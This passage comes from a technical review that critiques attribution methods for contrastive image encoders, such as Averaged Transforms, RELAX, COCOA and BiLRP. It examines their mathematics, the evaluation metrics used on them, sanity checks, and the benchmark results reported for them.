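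The difference also affects which regions stand out. Greyscale conversion leaves white snow unchanged, so Integrated Gradients scores it zero. Averaged Transforms can give it a high score, because snow is bright and the similarity may be sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients shows more directly which altered pixels lowered the similarity. Sammani and colleagues recommend their own method for a similar purpose.

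After averaging, the demo's code takes absolute values and keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, so the scores would no longer add up even if the code had multiplied by the difference.

The resemblance ends with the second map. The first image never moves along the path, so nothing in its map corresponds to Integrated Gradients.

### Exact invariance

Suppose the encoder is exactly invariant to the chosen transformation, so that $f(t^z(x)) = f(x)$ for every image and every strength. Then $u(x_2^z) = u(x_2)$, and

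$$s(x_1, x_2^z) = s(x_1, x_2)$$

for every $x_1$. The two sides are the same function of $x_1$ and have the same gradient. The average of $Z$ equal gradients is that gradient, and the method returns

$$M_1 = x_1 \odot \frac{\partial s(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_1}$$

which is plain Input × Gradient. This also holds with Guided Backpropagation, since the modified backward pass starts from the same vectors each time.

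For the second image, the result is equally simple if the program differentiates through the transformation with respect to $x_2$ and multiplies by $x_2$. The released code doesn't do this, so the map's scale can change. If the full transformation reduces brightness to a fifth, the gradients grow as the image darkens, but the code multiplies them by smaller pixel values, and the second map is 54% as strong as plain Input × Gradient. The pixel ranking stays the same.

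When the second image is an altered copy of the first, as in the demo, both maps are blank because the pair matches perfectly at every strength.

The proof requires the encoder to be invariant at every intermediate step, and this condition fails when the steps are double exposures. For example, an encoder for two-pixel images might output the sum of the pixels and their squared difference. It maps both the image $(3, 1)$ and its flip $(1, 3)$ to $(4, 4)$, so it is exactly invariant to flips. But it maps their half-and-half mixture $(2, 2)$ to $(4, 0)$, which has a similarity of only 0.71 to the original's output. With the shortcut, the method would therefore give this encoder a map with non-zero scores that describe its response to overlaid pictures.

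### What this implies for the invariance claim

With real intermediate strengths, averaging can change the first map only if the encoder's output depends on the strength, and how much the map can change depends on the pair. If two altered versions of the second image have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, their gradients with respect to $x_1$ differ by at most $0.14\,\|J\|$. That difference may not matter much for two different photographs with a similarity of 0.70, because the gradient itself can be as large as $0.71\,\|J\|$. For two views of one photograph with a similarity of 0.99, the whole gradient is at most $0.14\,\|J\|$, so a change of strength can replace the map entirely.

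Describing the method as building invariance into the explanation is therefore misleading. Averaging adds nothing if the encoder is invariant, because the plain gradient already reflects that, and it doesn't make the map invariant if the encoder isn't. Recolouring the first photograph changes the point at which the program computes $J$, and the algorithm has no step to correct for the resulting change in the map. Making the map stable would require averaging over altered versions of the first image as well.

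Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrarily chosen strength, as intended, but the result still depends on the full-strength copy at the end of the line. For two views of the same photograph, the averaged map describes the encoder's remaining sensitivity to the augmentation. If the first map highlights a dog's head under colour jitter, small changes to those pixels would move the photograph's output towards or away from the outputs of its recoloured copies. The head may also make the two views similar, but the map is not evidence of that.

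## How well Averaged Transforms performs

Sammani and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and tested Averaged Transforms on five encoders: SimCLRv2 at normal width (1×) and double width (2×), Barlow Twins, SimSiam and MoCo v3. MoCo v3 used a Vision Transformer and the others a ResNet-50. For comparison, they ran Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad on the same encoders, each with and without Guided Backpropagation. Compared with Input × Gradient, averaging over augmentation strengths changed most scores by 0.01 or less, whereas Guided Backpropagation changed some by more than 0.2.

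### Measures for pairs of maps

A similarity score has two attribution maps, one for each image, so Sammani and colleagues adapted three measures designed for classifiers. Insertion and deletion work as before, except that the program records the similarity instead of a class score. *Average drop* measures how much of the similarity is lost when the program keeps only the regions that the map marks as important. Its usual form is

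$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; s_i - s_i')}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of pair $i$ before masking and $s_i'$ the similarity afterwards. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 counts as 0.25, and a rise counts as 0. Lower values are better.

Each measure has two versions. In the *simultaneous* version, the program changes both images together. For insertion and deletion, it restores or removes 224 pixels per image at each step, so a 224 × 224 image takes 224 steps. In the *conditional* version, it changes one image and leaves the other intact, then swaps their roles and averages the two results, which doubles the running time.

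Simultaneous deletion is hard to interpret because the two images end up identical, with a similarity of 1, once the program has replaced every pixel in both with the same colour. Suppose a pair's similarity goes from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.70, 0.85 and finally 1.00 as the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The area under this curve is 0.81, although the maps may have ranked the pixels well. Sammani and colleagues attribute the gradual change in the simultaneous curves to the context that remains in both images. Another likely cause is that the two images look more alike as they become mostly blank.

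The simultaneous areas also depend on whether the two maps mark corresponding parts of the images. Removing a dog's head from both pictures keeps them alike, but removing the head from one and the paws from the other makes them differ. Matching maps therefore tend to raise both areas, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. The conditional versions avoid this problem because one image stays whole.

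### Scores on the five encoders

The table gives results for SimCLRv2 1×. Arrows show whether higher or lower values are better. "Guided" means with Guided Backpropagation, and "noisy" is the variant the paper marks N.

| Method | Insertion, simultaneous ↑ | Insertion, conditional ↑ | Deletion, simultaneous ↓ | Deletion, conditional ↓ | Average drop, simultaneous ↓ | Average drop, conditional ↓ |
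|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.895 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.931 |
| Input × Gradient, guided | 0.899 | 0.678 | 0.906 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.813 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.894 | 0.606 | 0.913 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.853 |
| SmoothGrad, guided | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.897 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.748 |
| Averaged Transforms | 0.898 | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.929 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.901 | 0.680 | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.807 |
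| Averaged Transforms, noisy | 0.855 | 0.569 | 0.843 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.911 |

The effect of averaging alone is the difference between plain Averaged Transforms and plain Input × Gradient:

| Measure | SimCLRv2 1× | SimCLRv2 2× | Barlow Twins | SimSiam | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, simultaneous ↑ | +0.003 | +0.004 | +0.006 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| Insertion, conditional ↑ | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
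| Deletion, simultaneous ↓ | +0.009 | +0.010 | +0.008 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Deletion, conditional ↓ | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Average drop, simultaneous ↓ | −0.005 | −0.011 | −0.035 | −0.028 | −0.021 |
| Average drop, conditional ↓ | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

On every encoder, averaging improved simultaneous insertion and average drop but made simultaneous deletion worse. Greater agreement between the two maps after averaging could explain all three changes. The blending shortcut would increase agreement because it computes the second map partly from mixtures that resemble the first image. The conditional scores, which don't depend on agreement between the maps, hardly changed.

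The noisy variant's results support this explanation. The variant adds noise to only one side of the pair, which should make the maps agree less. Its simultaneous scores move in the opposite direction: on SimCLRv2 1×, both areas fall and the average drop rises from 0.043 to 0.115. The noisy variant has the best simultaneous deletion score of all the gradient methods on every encoder, but that may only reflect poor agreement between its two maps.

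Sammani and colleagues give no error bars. If the difference between two methods varied across images with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average over 2,000 images would have a standard error of about 0.001. A gain of 0.003 could therefore be real, and the consistent signs across encoders suggest that it is, although all five tests use the same photographs. But a gain this small has little practical importance. One would also expect small changes from nearly invariant encoders, since averaging has no effect on an exactly invariant one.

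SmoothGrad did better than plain Averaged Transforms on all three conditional measures for every encoder. For example, its conditional insertion score on SimCLRv2 1× was 0.606, compared with 0.557 for plain Averaged Transforms. It also beat the noisy variant on every measure except simultaneous deletion. A likely reason is that only SmoothGrad averages different gradients around the first image.

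When both methods were combined with Guided Backpropagation, Averaged Transforms had higher insertion scores than SmoothGrad on both widths of SimCLRv2. On MoCo v3, SmoothGrad scored higher on both simultaneous insertion (0.911 against 0.902) and conditional insertion (0.769 against 0.752). It also scored slightly higher on both measures for Barlow Twins.

### Why the guided maps score higher

Guided Backpropagation alone raised the conditional insertion score of Input × Gradient from 0.558 to 0.678 on SimCLRv2 1×, and from 0.595 to 0.809 on SimSiam. Adding averaging raised the score by at most another 0.002 on any encoder. On MoCo v3, a Vision Transformer, Guided Backpropagation added only 0.006. Vision Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so a method that modifies ReLU units has few units to change.

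The insertion test may favour guided maps for a reason unrelated to the encoder. The test starts from a heavily blurred picture. Blur changes sharp edges far more than flat areas, so restoring edge pixels first quickly brings back much of what it removed. An edge detector, which doesn't use the encoder, might therefore score well. Sammani and colleagues didn't include an edge detector or a random pixel order among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from describing the encoder better.

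Deletion has a related problem with pixel-level maps, because removing scattered specks leaves a texture unlike anything in the training images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe partly occluded images as outlier-like. In their tests, they fill the hidden patches from a blurred copy to stay closer to ordinary photographs.

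The scattered specks may help explain why the measures rank gradient and occlusion maps so differently. On SimCLRv2 1×, Input × Gradient had a much better conditional deletion score than occlusion (0.102 against 0.217) but a much worse conditional average drop (0.931 against 0.295). Deleting specks damages the whole picture. Keeping only the specks leaves hardly any of it, whereas occlusion maps mark larger patches that remain recognisable when the rest is hidden.

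### How the paper counts its wins

Sammani and colleagues report that, among gradient methods, variants of Averaged Transforms scored best on five of seven measures for SimCLRv2 1× and six of seven for SimCLRv2 2×, though one of those six was a three-way tie. The seven measures include sensitivity to noise, and the counts combine results from three variants. For SimCLRv2 1×, the guided variant scored best on both insertion measures, the plain variant on simultaneous average drop, and the noisy variant on simultaneous deletion and sensitivity.

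Counting the other encoders in the same way gives two of six for Barlow Twins, four of seven for SimSiam and three of seven for MoCo v3. (The paper has no sensitivity score for Barlow Twins.)

In their summary, they average the two insertion scores over the five encoders. Guided Averaged Transforms does best, with a mean of 0.814, compared with 0.812 for guided Input × Gradient. Ordinary occlusion does best for the deletion and average-drop groups.

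Sammani and colleagues also compared explanation scores with the encoders' classification accuracy on ImageNet and found positive correlations in almost all their plots. For the gradient methods, they excluded SimSiam as an outlier, which left four encoders. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. They say more models would give a more precise result.

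### Sensitivity to noise and running time

*Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in a map caused by adding slight noise to the input. Lower values mean a more stable map.

| Method | SimCLRv2 1× | SimCLRv2 2× | SimSiam | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 1.386 | 1.799 | 2.306 | 3.121 |
| Input × Gradient, guided | 1.402 | 2.178 | 3.168 | 3.231 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.208 | 1.257 | 2.534 | 3.317 |
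| SmoothGrad, guided | 1.652 | 1.780 | 1.950 | 2.700 |
| Averaged Transforms | 1.581 | 1.910 | 1.876 | 2.772 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 1.448 | 2.301 | 1.711 | 2.270 |
| Averaged Transforms, noisy | 0.923 | 0.976 | 1.907 | 2.186 |

Sammani and colleagues' claim that Averaged Transforms has the lowest sensitivity on all these encoders is true only of its best variant, which is the guided one for SimSiam and the noisy one for the others. The plain method was less stable than Input × Gradient on both widths of SimCLRv2 and more stable on SimSiam and MoCo v3.

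On SimCLRv2, Averaged Transforms makes maps more stable only with added noise, which SmoothGrad also uses. The results therefore don't show that averaging over augmentation strengths is enough to stabilise a map. The noisy variant is more stable than SmoothGrad but has lower insertion scores, and stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness.

Averaged Transforms has a clearer advantage in speed. On one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, it took 0.41 seconds, compared with 2.26 seconds for SmoothGrad and 0.30 for Input × Gradient. Much of this advantage probably comes from needing fewer backward passes. SmoothGrad with nine samples instead of 50 would also be faster, though its maps would be noisier.

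### Visual examples

The paper's figures compare the methods on greyscale conversion, colour jitter and a 90° rotation. In some examples, averaging fades regions that don't correspond between the two images. This fits the simultaneous scores, which also suggest that averaging makes the maps agree more. However, closer agreement doesn't make the maps more faithful, and a few selected pictures can't show how often the improvement occurs.

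Averaged Transforms includes rotation, which wasn't used to train these encoders, on the expectation that contrastive models are invariant even to transformations they weren't trained with. Ericsson and Gouk's measurements give little support for this, since their MoCo-v2 encoder was hardly more invariant to rotation than an ordinary classifier.

### Scores for each augmentation

In another experiment, Sammani and colleagues applied Averaged Transforms to one transformation at a time. The table shows the results on simultaneous measures, without Guided Backpropagation.

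| Transformation | 1×: insertion ↑ | 1×: deletion ↓ | 1×: average drop ↓ | 2×: insertion ↑ | 2×: deletion ↓ | 2×: average drop ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.052 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.086 |
| Blur | 0.495 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.774 | 0.009 |
| Greyscale | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.055 | 0.948 | 0.887 | 0.111 |
| Solarisation | 0.824 | 0.907 | 0.014 | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.044 |
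| Rotation by 30° | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.697 | 0.698 | 0.027 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.002 | 0.605 | 0.679 | 0.011 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.785 | 0.898 | 0.005 | 0.731 | 0.827 | 0.016 |
| Rotation by 180° | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.011 | 0.830 | 0.861 | 0.027 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.028 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.044 |

They looked for the transformation with the best score on each measure. For SimCLRv2 1×, they concluded that a 60° rotation most affects the encoder's invariance. For 2×, they ranked blur, greyscale conversion and 60° rotation equally. They suggested that blur and greyscale conversion create harder examples by removing fine detail and colour, which helps the encoder learn invariance. They also concluded that contrastive models are invariant to rotation despite never training on it.

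The scores don't support these conclusions, because they depend heavily on how similar the two intact images are. The insertion curve ends at that similarity, so very similar pairs tend to have a large insertion area. Dissimilar pairs tend to have a small deletion area. Greyscale conversion does best on insertion probably because it barely changes the encoder's output, and 60° rotation does best on deletion probably because it changes the output a lot. Counting both results as evidence of impact on invariance combines opposite effects.

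The average drop has a similar flaw. If a photograph and its blurred copy start with low similarity, reducing both to a few specks can make them more alike. The formula counts this rise in similarity as a drop of zero, which would explain blur's nearly perfect score of 0.001.

The low insertion areas for rotation suggest weaker invariance than for colour changes or flips. The results for 30° and 60° may also reflect image processing, because rotating a square photograph by these angles, unlike 90° or 180°, leaves empty corners. The insertion area of about 0.5 for blur fits the evidence from Ericsson and Gouk, and from Rashtchian and colleagues, that contrastive encoders still respond to blur.

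Elsewhere in the paper, Sammani and colleagues call blur combined with strong darkening harmful. They applied both to 50 pairs and judged that 94% of the resulting explanations highlighted meaningless features. This need not contradict their view that blur is useful in training, since an encoder can learn from a difficult augmentation even if it handles extreme cases badly. But they support neither claim with an experiment that trained encoders with and without blur.

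Simultaneous insertion scores range from 0.495 to 0.961 depending on the transformation, a difference more than 100 times as large as the gain from averaging. The description of the main tests doesn't specify which transformations produced the pairs, so the small gains are difficult to reproduce.

### Randomisation checks and Guided Backpropagation

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't explain what the network learned.

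In their tests on image classifiers, randomising layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector. With Input × Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, because multiplying by the pixel values copies the photograph into the map. The signs of the scores did change, and the rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Averaged Transforms also multiplies by the pixel values, and its demo then takes absolute values, which removes the signs that would reveal the change.

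Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided maps resemble the input. Consider a layer with random filters, and let $y$ be one patch of the image. A filter $w$ passes a signal back only if it responds positively to the patch, so $w^{\top}y > 0$. If the filter's weights are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $c$, the average of such filters is

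$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w^{\top}y > 0\,] = c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

which has the same pattern as the patch. In a plain gradient, the signals from later layers have random signs, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 filters of size 3 × 3 are enough for a close copy. They also found that guided maps from a trained VGG-16 classifier were almost identical whichever class they explained.

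For a similarity score, choosing another partner image is equivalent to choosing another class. One could compare the same photograph with several partners and measure how much its guided map changes. If the map hardly changed, it couldn't explain why the photograph matched one partner better than another. Sammani and colleagues don't report this test.

Averaged Transforms was tested, with and without Guided Backpropagation, by randomising the encoder's weights from the top layer down. The maps became meaningless and, after a certain layer, completely blank, so the method was judged to pass the check.

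The blank maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the randomised encoder gives nearly the same output for every image, even a method that mostly copies edges will return a blank map, because a perfect match leaves no gradient to pass back. A stronger test would use a randomised encoder that still distinguishes between images, and rescale the maps before comparing them, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The published check relies on one figure judged by eye, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also measured the similarity between maps.

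Other researchers have questioned whether failing the randomisation check is a good reason to reject Guided Backpropagation. Binder and colleagues found that the method did poorly on this check but clearly beat plain gradients, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients in occlusion tests. They prove that the usual measure of similarity between maps favours noise, since two unrelated noisy maps always look different. A faithful map should also keep some structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the lake remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do.

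Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures also affects the result. Many ImageNet photographs contain one centred object, which maps for both trained and untrained networks may highlight. The researchers put two small pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one, so it does depend on the model in some cases. They conclude that passing such checks may not be enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

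Researchers still disagree about whether Guided Backpropagation is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as essentially an edge detector, and Tětková and Hansen found that it did poorly on their deletion test, in contrast to Binder and colleagues' occlusion results. The high insertion scores of guided Averaged Transforms are therefore uncertain evidence of faithfulness. These objections don't apply to the plain variant, but it scores almost the same as Input × Gradient.

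### Replications and later use

Sammani and colleagues released the first version of their paper in June 2022 and published the journal version in 2024. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the tests or published work using Averaged Transforms on encoders released since 2024.

Later studies of related models used other methods. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) compares Eigen-CAM with three related methods on encoders trained with VICRegL and SwAV. Arrighi and colleagues used Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM for their supervised contrastive networks. The study they consider closest to their own uses Grad-CAM during contrastive training to improve the positive pairs.

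## Methods that change what is explained

Averaged Transforms keeps the similarity of two images as its explanation target, so weak gradients still degrade its maps for closely matched pairs. Other methods replace the target or score pairs of regions instead of single pixels, and one changes how the encoder is trained.

### Similarity to the image's own representation

Someone may want to know what shaped the representation of a single photograph, with no second image involved. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, reduce this to one number. They hold the photograph's representation $f(x)$ fixed and define, for any input $\tilde{x}$,

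$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x)^{\top}f(\tilde{x})$$

Integrated Gradients, or any other attribution method that is linear in the model, can then explain $g_x$ at $\tilde{x} = x$. Features inactive in the photograph get no weight, and the most active ones get the most. If the method's scores sum to the target minus a baseline value, they sum here to $\|f(x)\|^2$ minus a constant. For an encoder that returns a two-pixel image unchanged, Input × Gradient gives the image $(3, 1)$ the scores 9 and 1, which sum to the image's squared length, 10.

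These gradients are nonzero because an inner product depends on the length of a vector as well as its direction. At $\tilde{x} = x$ the gradient of $g_x$ is half the gradient of $\|f(x)\|^2$, so a plain gradient map shows which pixel changes would lengthen the representation. SimCLR's loss depends only on the directions of representations, so the map describes a property the loss doesn't directly control.

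RELAX, from Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, uses the cosine similarity instead. The plain gradient of that similarity is zero at the original image, so RELAX hides random parts of the image many times and compares each masked copy with the original. The score of pixel $p$ is

$$R_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(x,\, x \odot m_n)\, m_n(p)$$

where $m_n(p)$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps the pixel, 0 if it hides it, and in between at soft edges. A pixel scores highly if the copies that keep it stay similar to the original. An irrelevant pixel doesn't score zero, because the copies that keep it still have some average similarity, so only differences between scores are informative.

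Hiding several regions at once helps when parts of the image are redundant. The earlier encoder adds up three dog regions and one grass region, so the photograph's vector is $(3, 1)$. Hiding one dog region lowers the similarity to the original by only 0.010, while hiding the grass lowers it by 0.051, so single-region occlusion ranks the grass first. If random masks keep each region half the time, the copies that keep a given dog region have an average similarity of 0.959, compared with 0.871 for the copies that keep the grass. RELAX therefore ranks the dog first.

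Integrated Gradients can also explain the cosine similarity of an image to itself if the encoder responds to the difference between the baseline and the image. A black baseline fails for the two-pixel encoder that ignores brightness, because every darker copy of $(3, 1)$ has a similarity of 1. A flat grey baseline of $(2, 2)$ gives scores of 0.044 and 0.061, which sum to the rise in similarity from 0.894 to 1.

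Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and claim that this keeps the error of each score below 0.01 with probability 0.99. However, the bound they use, Hoeffding's inequality with a range of $R = 1$, requires about 26,500 masks for that accuracy. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees an error below about 0.03 at the same probability. Setting $R = 1$ assumes that similarities lie between 0 and 1. This is true for a ResNet encoder, whose outputs are non-negative, but similarities between projection-head outputs can be negative, and the wider range would require four times as many masks.

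On SimCLR, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel lay on a labelled object in 68.7% of photographs from PASCAL VOC, compared with 59.9% for a gradient baseline. The baseline averages the gradients of all the encoder's outputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about gradients of a similarity score. RELAX also did better on a faithfulness measure (20.2 against 14.8), but Wickstrøm and colleagues computed it with AlexNet, a separate classifier, so it can't establish that the maps are faithful to SimCLR. In their user study, 13 people each chose the best explanation for 10 pictures, and RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes. Some participants said they preferred its focus on whole objects to the edges in the gradient maps.

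RELAX also estimates how much the similarity varies across the masks that keep a pixel. A variant, U-RELAX, removes pixels with high variation. This raised the AlexNet-based measure from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 for SwAV, another self-supervised model.

### Similarity to a chosen set of images

Lin and colleagues object that similarity to the image itself leaves most useful questions unanswered, such as why a photograph resembles pictures of dogs. Their method, COCOA (Contrastive Corpus Attribution), lets the user choose a set of images $C$, the *corpus*, and a contrast set $V$, the *foil*. Its target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

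$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} s(x, v)$$

Since each cosine is a dot product of unit vectors, this equals $u(x)^{\top}(\bar{c} - \bar{v})$, where $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the averages of the unit vectors in the corpus and the foil. A pixel scores highly if it turns the image's vector towards the corpus and away from the foil.

If COCOA's corpus consists of the altered copies of the second image and there is no foil, the gradient of $\gamma$ is the averaged gradient in the first map of Averaged Transforms. COCOA's main addition is therefore the foil, which cancels similarity due to features that almost all images share.

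Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on SimCLR trained on ImageNet and SimSiam trained on CIFAR-10. They used 100 corpus images per class, 1,500 random foil images and 250 test images. Their insertion and deletion tests recorded the probability that a linear classifier assigned to the corpus class, rather than the similarity. The results below are for Integrated Gradients on test images from the same class as the corpus. All the targets use cosine similarity, so the "label-free" target here differs from the original, which uses the inner product.

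| Explanation target | SimCLR: insertion ↑ | SimCLR: deletion ↓ | SimSiam: insertion ↑ | SimSiam: deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself (label-free) | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 |
| Similarity to the image itself, minus foil | 0.377 | 0.125 | 0.401 | 0.243 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.377 | 0.147 | 0.355 | 0.249 |
| COCOA | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.386 | 0.230 |
| Random pixel order | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

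On SimCLR, COCOA's insertion score is 0.060 above the label-free score, with 95% confidence intervals of only about ±0.006. On SimSiam, COCOA's insertion score is lower than the label-free target's with Integrated Gradients but higher with RISE (0.663 against 0.630), the random-mask method on which RELAX is based.

The test favours COCOA because it measures evidence for a class, and COCOA is given 100 images of that class. A label-free map could describe the image's representation perfectly and still get a lower score. The results are therefore good evidence that COCOA finds pixels related to the corpus, but weak evidence that the other maps misdescribe the encoder. COCOA's advantage is larger when the test image belongs to a different class from the corpus. On a network trained to find abnormal bone X-rays, COCOA's insertion score was 0.647, while the label-free target scored 0.394, slightly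 worse than random order (0.406).

Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to find which features keep SimCLR's classification correct after augmentation. They flipped, cropped and colour-jittered photographs and converted them to greyscale. They also applied two changes absent from SimCLR's training, a 90° rotation and *cutout*, which removes a patch. They used the original photograph as the corpus and random photographs as the foil, and produced the maps with RISE.

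For an English springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face in the original image and in every correctly classified version. The linear classifier mistook the rotated dog for a llama, and the map for that version highlighted the body. For a French horn, the important region was the piping. When cutout removed the piping, the classifier misclassified the image and the map highlighted only the player's face.

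These examples come closer than Averaged Transforms to showing what two views share, because RISE measures the effect of hiding whole regions. They don't show that missing augmentations caused the errors, since a classifier could fail to recognise a horn without its piping even if its encoder had trained with cutout. The examples are also few and were judged by eye.

### Scores for pairs of regions

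Second-order methods score every pair of features, one from each image, so they show which parts match. In a linear encoder with weight matrix $W$, the inner product of the two outputs already splits this way:

$$(Wx)^{\top}(Wx') = \sum_{i,j} (w_i^{\top}w_j)\, x_i x'_j$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$. A pair of pixels scores highly if both are bright and the encoder gives them similar directions.

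For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which builds the pair scores from ordinary LRP maps. For an encoder $\phi$ with $h$ output numbers, it computes an LRP map of each output for both images and combines them:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes multiplying every score in the first map by every score in the second. The resulting pair scores add up to the inner product if the network has no bias terms.

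Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with known answers. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so a correct explanation should link only the matching digits. Multiplying second derivatives by the input values came close to this but added spurious negative links. BiLRP greatly reduced these links when a parameter that favours positive contributions was small but not zero.

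The inner product also avoids a blank map for a perfectly matched pair. Its mixed second derivative is $J_{\phi}(x)^{\top}J_{\phi}(x')$, where $J_{\phi}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$, and this need not be zero when the images are identical. When Eberle and colleagues compared a picture of an animal with itself, BiLRP linked the eyes, nose and ears.

Differentiating the cosine twice would be less useful. If the direction $u(x)$ is exactly invariant to brightness, its derivative along $x$ is zero, so the pair scores sum to zero, as Input × Gradient scores do. In a network without bias terms, doubling the brightness doubles the length of the output but keeps its direction, so the inner product still has a total to divide among pairs.

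BiLRP requires a lot of computation. Two 224 × 224 images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, and a 2,048-number representation requires 4,096 LRP maps. To reduce this, Eberle and colleagues used smaller images, projected the representation randomly onto 100 dimensions and pooled the scores into patches. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to unsupervised models, and it also combines pixels into patches and leaves out links close to zero. Sammani and colleagues object that users need to know which LRP rule suits each layer and need new rules for new kinds of layer.

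BiLRP is especially relevant to augmentation because it can show which parts of the images produce a measured invariance. Eberle and colleagues divided the average similarity of nearby video frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. In a VGG-16 classifier, this ratio rose from 2.30 in an early layer to 4.00 in the last convolutional layers, which suggests that the deeper features tolerate movement better. BiLRP partly supported this interpretation. For a diver turning in the air, it linked the rotating parts of the body. But for a footballer taking a corner, much of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag. For a golfer, much of it came from a small red object in the grass, so the network seemed invariant to movement partly because some objects in the picture hadn't moved.

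The same problem could affect the similarity scores in studies of contrastive encoders. Two crops of a photograph of a dog may match because both contain the same fence post, and the score doesn't show whether the encoder matched the post or recognised the dog.

Möller and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two inputs and $r$ a reference input whose output is the zero vector. If $\bar{J}_a$ and $\bar{J}_b$ are the average derivatives of the encoder along the lines from $r$ to each input, the score of feature pair $(i, j)$ is

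$$A_{ij} = (a - r)_i\,\big(\bar{J}_a^{\top}\bar{J}_b\big)_{ij}\,(b - r)_j$$

These scores sum exactly to the inner product, with or without bias terms. In one example with sentences, an approximation with 500 steps was within 0.001 of the true score. Moeller and colleagues generalised the method to any pair of differentiable encoders, including CLIP's, where it links caption phrases to image regions.

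The most recent application, *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, uses these scores to link words to image patches in a study of where people look. Agreement with human gaze is useful for psychology, but it doesn't test faithfulness, because a model can match a word to a part of the picture that people ignore.

### Interaction-CAM and Pairwise Occlusion

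Sammani and colleagues proposed two further methods alongside Averaged Transforms. Interaction-CAM modifies Grad-CAM so that the weight of each channel depends on both images. Let $A_1^k$ and $A_2^k$ be the responses of channel $k$ in a convolutional layer. The map for the first image is

$$E_1 = \sum_k \big[\,j^k g_1^k\,\big]_+ A_1^k$$

The *joint activation* $j^k$ is the product of the channel's pooled responses in the two images, so it is large only if both images contain the feature. The program finds $g_1^k$ by comparing the gradients of channel $k$ in the first image with those of every channel in the second and keeping the largest inner product. The brackets set negative weights to zero.

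In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, average pooling gives each channel the same gradient at every position, so the inner products in the gradient term reduce to products of two numbers. When the score is the cosine of the pooled, non-negative features, the second image's gradients include both signs unless they are all zero. The largest product is therefore never negative, even for a channel with a negative gradient. This prevents the weakening of shared features that Barkan and colleagues found in Grad-CAM maps, but it also means that the map can't show whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the similarity.

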